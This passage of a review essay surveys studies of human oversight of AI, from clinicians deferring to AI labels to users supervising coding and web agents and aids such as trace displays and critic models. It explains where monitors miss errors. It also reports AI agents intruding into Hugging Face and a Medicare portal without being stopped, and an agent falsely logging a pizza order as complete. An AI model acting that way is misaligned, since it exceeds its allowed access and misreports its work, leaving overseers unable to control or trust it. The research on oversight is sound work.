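In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 patients with an invented disease, one at a time, and decided whether to give each one an invented drug. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. The physicians learned each patient's result immediately after deciding. At the end, they rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from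 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points.

The physicians treated 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. Their rating was almost exactly right for the second group, the supposedly unresponsive patients, but much too high for the first.

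The physicians' own decisions had made the labels look true. The average physician treated most of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 recovered, and treated fewer of the 30 others, so about 14 did. To discover that the labels were worthless, she would have had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but she had left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

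The second experiment partly removed that excuse. For its 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and they rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero for both groups. They were now wrong about the drug as well as the labels. The error about the drug had little to do with the AI, because people often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway, especially when most patients get better.

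The conditions were artificial. The disease was fictitious, the physicians knew nothing else about the patients, and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that a doctor can reasonably defer to a classification when she has no knowledge of her own to set against it. This is a better defence of the physicians' treatment decisions than of their ratings of the drug, because they had 60 results to go on when they rated it. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system made no measurable difference to how they treated the patients, so an employer could not solve the problem by choosing sceptical doctors.

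In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 medical professionals classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that was supposedly 96% accurate. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves and lowered their accuracy over four blocks of ten, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. In the last block, the sound wave shown on screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further clue that the system was malfunctioning.

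Accuracy with the AI fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and each sound had only two possible labels, so answering correctly meant rejecting the recommendation. Participants therefore rejected 58% of the wrong recommendations, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

In the first block, participants showed the opposite weakness and rejected correct recommendations. They scored 81.45%, but would have scored 90% by accepting everything. They must have rejected at least 9.5% of the system's correct recommendations, and more if they caught any of its errors.

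Half of the participants had to classify each sound on their own before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. This is a *cognitive forcing* technique, a step that makes people think before they receive advice. In the last block, the participants who judged first were right 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the recommendation first. The researchers had expected judging first to help, because people who have committed to an answer should notice when the recommendation differs from it. With ten sounds per block and 24 people per group, the gap may be partly due to chance, but it does not support the technique.

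The first answers of the people who judged alone did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, but their final answers did, so on balance they were replacing right answers with wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers also dropped, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the machine. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

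Wrong advice can also make doctors more confident. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study with general practitioners, incorrect advice about skin lesions lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points but raised the doctors' confidence by 5.7 points. Doctors' confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether they have caught an error.

The size of the error probably matters too. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation in which a fictitious AI recommended unsafe drug and fluid doses to physicians. The researchers made these doses extremely high or low, and warn that this may exaggerate how often physicians would stop unsafe advice in practice. Errors about the heart sounds were harder to notice, because a faint murmur is hard to hear with or without an AI.

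### Child-welfare workers and a miscalculated score

The best evidence that professionals resist wrong outputs comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving workers at its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for each reported family. Two statistical models used public records to estimate how likely each child was to be reported again or removed from home. The worker then decided whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending someone to investigate. If the score for removal risk reached 18, the system displayed a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline.

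Some families' scores were displayed incorrectly because database queries had returned zeros for parts of their history, or because information about the adults in a case sometimes changed later. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what the workers had done in 11,802 reports.

The workers were using the tool, since their decisions followed its risk estimates more closely after its introduction than before. But they departed from it more often when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They screened in the highest-risk reports at roughly the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

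The workers were less good at correcting scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all the reports that the system marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked wrongly. The nine-point difference shows some ability to recognize wrong marks, but more than half of the wrongly marked families still faced an investigation, although some may have needed one for reasons outside the score.

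The workers' other sources of information explain much of this. They had heard the telephone call, which the score did not take into account. They could also open the county's records, where the family's history was correct even when the score had counted it as zero. They had learned to read those records before the score existed, so they could interpret them without it. The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a list of the inputs might have exposed the zeros, or might have discouraged the workers from opening the records at all.

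The workers may not have suspected that any score was wrong. If they based their decisions mostly on the call and the records, they would have disagreed with wrong scores more often than with right ones anyway. The study can't rule this out, and the fault came to light some time after the launch, apparently not through any worker's suspicions. The correction worked for the families either way, but a fault that nobody reports stays in the county's system. The participants in the heart-sound trial likewise rejected many wrong recommendations without realising that the AI had deteriorated.

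The recalculated score is also an estimate, so agreement with it doesn't prove that the workers were right, but the later investigations support them. Among screened-in families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Overrides can also do harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), a study of bail decisions in Kentucky. After judges there began to receive risk scores, the gap in incarceration rates between black and white defendants grew. This was partly because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more, and partly because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was black. This shows that overrides made the decisions less equal, but not whether they also made them less accurate about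 who would reoffend or fail to appear. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable racial difference in how closely workers followed the tool.

### Whether the person improves the result

Catching some errors is not enough if the person also rejects many right answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

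On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). The AI was often better at the task than the people were, so its advice improved their results, but leaving the task to the AI would have improved them more.

In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected, combining a human with an AI gave better results than either alone when the human was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment found both outcomes using the same design for two tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. At identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest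 that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

A short calculation shows how demanding this is. Let A be the share of the AI's answers that are right. In a task with two possible answers, a person who rejects a share h of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones ends up with an accuracy of

A·(1 − f) + (1 − A)·h.

This exceeds A only if h / f > A / (1 − A). If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person's catch rate must be more than nine times her false-alarm rate. The supervisor who catches 60% of errors and objects to 5% of right actions would make decisions more accurate if the AI were less than about 92% accurate, and less accurate if the AI were better than that. Her false alarms do more damage here than with the ticket agent, because rejecting a right answer in a yes-or-no decision produces a wrong one.

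Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI, such as chatbots, in 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons allowed the second calculation. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors.

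Neither analysis shows that people should stop supervising an AI that outperforms them. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person received advice and then made the decision, rather than watching an agent act and stepping in. The experiments also measured average performance, which usually counts a catastrophic error the same as a trivial one. A supervisor who slightly lowers the average may still be worth having if she stops the one action that would have wiped a database. But the results do undermine the assumption that adding a person always improves the outcome.

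The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from explanations or from showing the AI's confidence. The 2026 analysis associated explanations with larger gains over people working alone, and found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. These comparisons were exploratory, and the experiments differed in many other ways.

### What people had when they caught errors

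The call workers' clearest advantage was independent information. The telephone call was not an input to the score, so it could reveal things that recalculating the score would not. The radiologists and the participants in the heart-sound trial could also check the evidence, but it was the same image or recording that the AI had supposedly analysed, and interpreting it was the difficult part. The woman with the museum tickets, like the call workers, has independent information, because she knows that the visit is on the 14th regardless of what the agent displays.

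Feedback helps if it shows a person what she would need to see to change her mind. In the simulators, drivers who had already been through one takeover handled the next one faster, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. The physicians Vinas studied received feedback after every patient and still learned the wrong lesson, because they had seldom tried the alternative. A safety driver gets the least useful kind of feedback, since she mostly learns from dozens of uneventful trips that she doesn't need to watch.

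The hotline's call workers could open a family's records before deciding, while the operator in Tempe would have had a few seconds at most. Studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that time pressure and complex tasks both increase overreliance on automated advice. However, extra time did not prevent overreliance in the heart-sound trial, where participants could replay each recording as often as they liked.

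Finally, the person needs the authority to act on what she has noticed. The call workers could decline even mandatory screen-ins if a supervisor agreed, and they declined about a third of them. None of these studies varied authority alone, so its separate effect is unknown. Some research suggests that people follow automated advice less blindly when they have to answer for their decisions. Kentucky's judges had ample authority, but some used it to reject the scores more often for black defendants than for white ones.

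## When users of AI agents step in

Like the call workers, users of AI agents have independent information and the authority to act on it, but they still have to notice that something is wrong. Coding and web agents can log every interruption, so companies and researchers can now count how often users step in. The logs don't record which of the agent's actions were wrong, which limits what researchers can learn from the counts.

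### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

The largest count of interruptions comes from Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code. It measured interruptions per *turn*, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking first, in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, which suggests that they had not stopped supervising.

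Both figures can rise because approving and interrupting are two ways of supervising the same work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings required approval before every file change and every command to the operating system. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, so she has nothing to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, she can object only by interrupting. Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

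That is probably only part of the explanation. If the interruption rate depended only on whether auto-approval was on, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with it and 1% without it. Those rates would produce 5% overall when 20% of sessions use auto-approval, and 9% when 40% do. This calculation is rough because it treats shares of sessions as shares of turns, but such a wide gap seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks and have a better sense of when the agent needs them.

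The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Some of these users may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

Users also supervised individual steps less when the work was complicated. On the public API, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which may explain much of the difference.

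### Why interruptions don't measure a catch rate

Calculating users' catch rate requires knowing how many of the agent's actions were wrong. Suppose users interrupt nine of every 100 turns, and each interruption corrects an error. They caught 90% of the errors if ten of the 100 turns contained one, but only 20% if 45 did.

The rise from 5% to 9% also doesn't show whether experienced users catch a larger share of errors. If new users' agents err in 10 turns out of 100, and experienced users' agents err in 20 because their tasks are harder, experienced users catch 45% of errors and new users 50%, even though experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often. A fall in interventions is equally hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. The higher success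 rate makes it plausible that staff had less to correct, but the drop in interventions alone could also mean that they had stopped looking for errors.

Not every interruption corrects an error, as Anthropic's breakdown of the reasons showed. The count of interruptions also leaves out objections users make after the agent has finished, which are the majority.

### What developers object to

*SWE-chat* covers both kinds of objection. Its sessions come from public code repositories whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that records a coding agent's actions and links them to the developer's commits (saved changes). The first release, in April 2026, contained almost 6,000 sessions from about 200 repositories, and most of the sessions used Claude Code.

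In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 5% of turns, which is close to Anthropic's figure, and in 39% of turns they objected after the agent had finished. A September revision with three times as many sessions put these figures at 4.5% and 45.7%, so users objected afterwards about ten times as often as they interrupted. Objecting afterwards makes sense for code, because a developer can usually discard a bad change before committing it, but it would be a poor way to supervise an agent that sends emails or makes payments.

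The researchers divided the later objections into three kinds. In a *correction*, the user redirects the agent, as when one user pointed out that the agent had overlooked an available data field. In a *rejection*, the user refuses the work, as when someone reversed the agent's committed changes and asked for a completely different approach. In a *failure report*, the user reports that the result doesn't work, as with the screenshot of a broken feature. In a *hard interruption*, the fourth kind of objection, the user stops the agent while it is working, as the user with the README did.

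*SWE-chat*'s figure of 45% of turns combines corrections, rejections and failure reports, and it is rough because a small language model classified the messages. On a sample of 100 messages, its labels matched human labels 79% of the time on whether a message was an objection and 67% of the time on which kind it was. The model was also instructed to count a change of requirements as a correction, and to lean towards an objection when a doubtful message contained words such as "wrong" or "broken". Users may therefore have found fault in far fewer than 45% of turns.

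The data also omit some of the worst runs, because Entire saved no session if a user gave up and discarded everything the agent had done. And one error can produce several objections. In a session that scored 10 out of 100 for success, the user repeatedly corrected the agent, but it kept changing the wrong animation setting. Counting objections would make this user look very vigilant, although she may have noticed only one mistake.

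The two studies also differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In the April release of *SWE-chat*, Claude Code asked for clarification in 1.1% to 2.6% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, and users interrupted in 3.3% to 6.0%. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. The example of a clarification in *SWE-chat* uses a special tool that gives the user a list of options, so questions in ordinary text may not have been counted.

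### Twenty people with a web agent

Researchers can seldom tell from logs why someone stepped in. Guo and colleagues could ask, because they recruited their 20 participants and had them comment after each task. Each participant did ten tasks the researchers had chosen, such as finding the trade-in value of a video game, and ten of their own. The agent, which used GPT-4o, ran in the participant's browser and highlighted each action it proposed. The participant could pause it or take over at any time.

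The researchers measured *intervention frequency* as the number of separate interventions divided by the total number of steps the person and the agent took. *Intensity* is the number of steps the person took divided by the number the agent took. Suppose the woman buying museum tickets pauses the agent once and makes two clicks to change the date, and the agent takes 18 steps. Her intervention frequency is 1/20, or 5%, and her intensity is 2/18, or about 11%. Her hand-back rate is 100%, because the agent carried on after her only intervention.

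On the researchers' tasks, participants took an average of 1.6 steps and the agent took 7.1. On their own tasks, participants took 0.9 and the agent took 6.1. The paper also reports a total of 1,476 human steps, but these averages imply only about 500 over the 400 tasks. The averages are more believable because they imply 2,640 agent steps, close to the stated total of 2,748. They also roughly match the reported intensities of 21.63% and 16.06%, whereas 1,476 human steps would make the intensity more than 50%.

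People stepped in less on their own tasks, even though they presumably knew best what they wanted from them. The agent may have had fewer chances to go wrong on these tasks, because they were shorter and 58% of them only involved looking something up.

Participants gave three main reasons for stepping in. Some were correcting errors, such as when the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product or repeated a useless action in a loop. Others stepped in because the agent went against a preference, such as a toothpaste brand they had not thought to mention. A third group helped with things the agent couldn't do, such as operating a drop-down menu or passing a test meant to keep bots out. The third group also includes people who stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, particularly on tasks they were repeating after an earlier failure.

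The researchers then grouped the participants by how often and when they intervened, how much they did, and whether they handed control back.

| Style | How often they stepped in | When | Whether they handed control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Seldom |
| Hands-on | Often, with many steps | Fairly late | Some of the time |
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | – |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Nearly always |

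These styles describe 20 people aged 20 to 30, and the researchers had set the clustering method to find four groups. The styles are useful examples of how people differ, but a larger study might find others. Counting only interventions would make takeover users look careless, even though some of them finished the task themselves.

The limits of this evidence are clearest in the hands-off group. Guo and colleagues trained a model to predict when users would step in, but found no usable interventions in this group's runs. The agent may have made no mistakes for these users, or they may have missed the ones it made. Participants could also attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the data leave out errors in the other attempts.

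### When people stop checking

To measure what share of errors people catch, researchers have to know where the errors are. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) planted errors in an agent's code after interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about when they stop checking.

The interviewees checked less when they were in a hurry, when little depended on the result and when the AI had done well so far. One examined its work carefully at first and stopped once she believed it was doing a good job. Another read very little of what the agent did unless the result didn't work. Some did other things while the agent ran, such as watching YouTube. One knew he wasn't checking and called it "more of a discipline problem", while another thought she might not even realise she wasn't checking when she was busy. A third began checking again after an AI cited an article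 that didn't exist.

Checking less can be sensible when a task matters little. But these people decided how much to check partly by whether the result seemed to work, and a result that contains an error can still seem to work.

In the experiment, 36 people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Their code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

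Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They recognised four more but failed to fix them, so their catch rate was about 45%. This is lower than the 60% in the worked example, although the participants had the requirements in front of them and the code was short. Results varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged classes when one began just as the other ended.

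Very few people had simply neglected to check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each of the 43 unfixed defects had escaped:

| What the participant did | Defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
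| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

The billing program shows why general checks achieve so little. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the fault, and a test with a cancelled charge would have given the right answer. To find the fault, someone had to think of testing refunds, enter a charge and an equal refund, expect a balance of zero and notice that it wasn't.

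In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five, so their confidence didn't help to identify failures. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, though part of the extra time must have gone into the fix itself. They also spent more of that time without typing when they fixed the defect, which suggests that reading and thinking, which a count of clicks and messages wouldn't capture, mattered more than activity.

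Skill in Python seemed to help. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so the fact that Anthropic's experienced users interrupt more may not mean that they catch more errors. They may have learned how to work with the agent without getting better at finding faults in its code.

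Learning about their own mistakes may have helped participants too. After the first three tasks, they saw which of their solutions had been wrong, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second half, but they interpreted the evidence better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and one participant said she had begun to suspect a trap, which people at work don't usually do.

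A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A drop does fit the account of the interviewee who relaxed after watching the AI succeed.

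### Errors that users see and errors that stay hidden

Users are most likely to act on an error when it changes something they were going to look at anyway, such as when a feature breaks, a check fails or an agent gets stuck in a loop. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people readily dealt with the failures that the checks exposed, although they had little choice because they could not hand in the code until it passed. An action that contradicts a known preference is also easy to recognise if it appears on the screen.

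Some evidence suggests that users prefer to object early. Claude Code has a planning mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it edits any files. In the September revision of *SWE-chat*, leaving this mode accounted for 0.1% of the agents' actions but was the last action before 14.7% of the hard interruptions. At that moment, the user has a short plan to read and nothing to undo. In some of these interruptions, the user may have been rejecting a plan that the agent had submitted for approval, in which case the system started the exchange. The web study gives less support, because two of its four groups tended to step in late.

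Security flaws are much harder to see, because a program with a flaw usually runs normally. *SWE-chat* checked each project before and after every commit with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns. In the April release, commits from sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code introduced 0.76 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.08 where people wrote all the code themselves. Users objected to the agent's work about equally often in both kinds of session, so their objections didn't prevent the extra flaws.

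Not all of Semgrep's findings are serious, and some developers may have seen a flaw and accepted it. But the comparison shows how a user can correct an agent constantly, perhaps about the layout of a page, and still commit code with faults she never looked for.

In two cases in 2026, nobody stopped the agent in time, so a count of interruptions would have included neither. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, one was an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The other was access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, which OpenAI learned of only in August.

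## Aids for finding errors in an agent's work

An agent's mistake often leaves some sign in its trace, but a full trace is usually too long to read. A summary is quicker to read, but it can leave out the mistake. For example, if an agent buying tickets picks the wrong date, the summary "chose a date, added two tickets and paid" is accurate but doesn't reveal the mistake, because it doesn't include the date.

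### What people miss in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that shows each step as a collapsible banner. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm each had the agent do three tasks at the same time: put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save on four aquarium visits by buying annual passes.

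Excluding runs that hit a time limit or a technical fault, participants and the agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations wrong. The most common error in the aquarium task was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which happened in six runs. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right total.

Even careful reading of the trace would not have revealed the error in the failed pizza order, because the agent had recorded adding three items when the basket held only two. The participant read this record and believed it. Other participants had doubts but dismissed them. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted the result anyway.

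Most participants also wanted to do something else while the agent worked and check the result later. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish auditing an agent's work afterwards from monitoring it in real time and steering it. In the other two trace studies, which tested auditing, participants imagined they had returned to a finished task and had to decide whether the agent's answer was right.

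### Flowchart, citations and specification

The second study compared three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. The *flowchart* had a box for each important action and arrows showing their order. The *citation* display was a short paragraph justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The *specification* had a checklist of requirements that a right answer must meet and a list of assumptions the agent had made.

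For the museum tickets, "the date is Saturday the 14th" would be a requirement and "any time of day will do" would be an assumption. The list of assumptions could help especially with unwanted actions, because it shows the user choices she didn't know the agent had made.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to judge one right answer and two wrong ones. They could also say they had too little information, which counted as correct for some tasks.

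| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification seems to have helped people tell wrong answers from right ones, since they caught more errors with it without rejecting more right answers. But people used each display on different tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. People also spent longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, partly because they found it hard to follow what the agent had done from two lists.

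The flowchart probably did badly because a wrong run can follow the same steps as a right one. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the ticket purchase would show the agent opening the calendar, choosing a date and paying, which are also the steps of a correct purchase.

None of the three displays could have exposed the pizza error, because they all relied on the agent's own account. If the agent claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed it as met.

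### A faster display with the same catch rate

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the user to the highlighted passage or screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

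Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgements in 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The new interface scored higher only because participants rejected two right answers with the old one and none with the new one.

They did find errors faster, in an average of 229.6 seconds instead of 270.8. The researchers expressed this difference as a Hedges' g of −0.65, the measure that Vaccaro and colleagues used in their meta-analyses. Its formula, in which J is the correction for small samples, is:

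g = J · (M₁ − M₂) / s, where J ≈ 1 − 3 / (4·df − 1).

M₁ and M₂ are the two average times, s is their pooled standard deviation (about 61.7 seconds), and df is the total number of results minus two. With 13 caught errors in each group, df is 24 and J is 0.97, which gives an effect size of −0.65. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

The study had so few people that even a medium effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface might make people much faster or slightly slower. For accuracy, g was 0.18 with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the study may have been too small to detect a large improvement. The speed comparison also covers only the errors that people found, and they may have found easier ones with one interface than with the other.

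When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks raised confidence, because they are easy to see and sometimes wrong. This is worrying because users who feel surer of a wrong answer have less reason to check it again before acting on it.

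People might catch fewer errors in everyday use than in this study. Participants could use a browser, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't take that much trouble outside a study. These checks may also have hidden a difference between the two interfaces.

### Advice that makes people repeat the model's errors

Besides displays that rearrange the record of an agent's work, people can use an AI model to help them judge it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested two kinds of help on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions included whether a robot's plan was unsafe, whether an assistant was being deceptive, and which claims about a culture were true. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online.

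In one condition, people answered questions without help. In another, they saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale, and chose the final answer. In a third, Google's Gemini divided the question into subtasks, filled in the parts where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's answer.

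Overall accuracy barely changed. The groups were right on 62.5% of questions unaided, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% unaided to 20.6% with its candidate answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the subtasks. These figures measure the share of the model's mistakes that the human answers would have corrected. They are not quite catch rates, because people answered the questions themselves instead of reviewing a given answer, and the unaided groups never saw the model's answers.

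Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions, so the comparison for every 1,000 questions looks like this:

| Questions | Right answers, unaided | Right answers, with Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 347 that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| 653 that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

People lost 56 corrections and gained 48 right answers on questions Sonnet had already answered correctly. These changes nearly cancel in the average, but someone who already has Sonnet's answers gains nothing from the 48, while each of the 56 was a chance to correct an error. If someone could always tell whose answer to use, combining Sonnet with the unaided groups would give 78% accuracy, and combining it with the assisted groups only about 72%. With the subtasks, overall accuracy rose by two points while corrections fell by about two-fifths, so an employer who measured only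 accuracy would have concluded that the help worked.

The part of the study closest to supervising an agent used plans for robots. Unaided groups judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly. Accuracy was lower with the candidate answers (81.2%) and with the subtasks (84.9%).

Shi and colleagues tried to keep people from deferring to the model by shuffling the candidates and hiding its confidence in each. But when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose a candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying and 16% on a set about emotional intelligence. The subtasks had a different weakness, which was that Gemini filled in 96% of them in advance on the questions about culture, so people were mostly checking its work.

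The researchers recruited for each condition separately and can't show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. On one set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with the candidate answers, probably in part because Sonnet gave its advice without web search there. But both kinds of help raised accuracy on questions about bias by more than 30 points. Advice can be useful when the model knows more than the person, but the loss of corrections appeared with both methods and both models.

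The results don't favour replacing the person with a second model. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were more strongly correlated with each other (0.60) than people's errors were with a model's (0.41). But it is hard to know when to believe the person. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, chosen after the fact, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using only the better of the human and the model.

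### AI critics

An AI critic is a more promising aid than a list of candidate answers because it points to a suspected fault that the person can check. If a critic tells the woman with the museum tickets that the order is for the 15th, she can confirm the date at a glance.

The best-known example is OpenAI's CriticGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how language models were trained to write comments on problems in code that another model had written. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", although most of that data wasn't code.

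However, the critics sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a reviewer to break working code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. Filtering out invented bugs is useful because a supervisor who keeps acting on them will soon learn to ignore the critic. But the result falls short of the hope that a person and a critic together would find errors that neither finds alone.

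Later research on this kind of help has had mixed results, according to Shi and colleagues. In debate, where two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, the judge benefits mainly when the models have information that she lacks. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2026 fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. For the ticket agent, this would mean showing the order summary beside the original request, with no green tick.

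CriticGPT is two years old, and a current model would presumably find more bugs. But better models haven't removed the problem of deference, which Shi and colleagues found in judgements they collected in July and August 2026. McAleese's contractors also reviewed finished code, so their results don't show whether a critic helps someone watching an agent work, who has less time to check the critic's claims. Vasudev and colleagues found that warnings sent straight to an agent can derail it.

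### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

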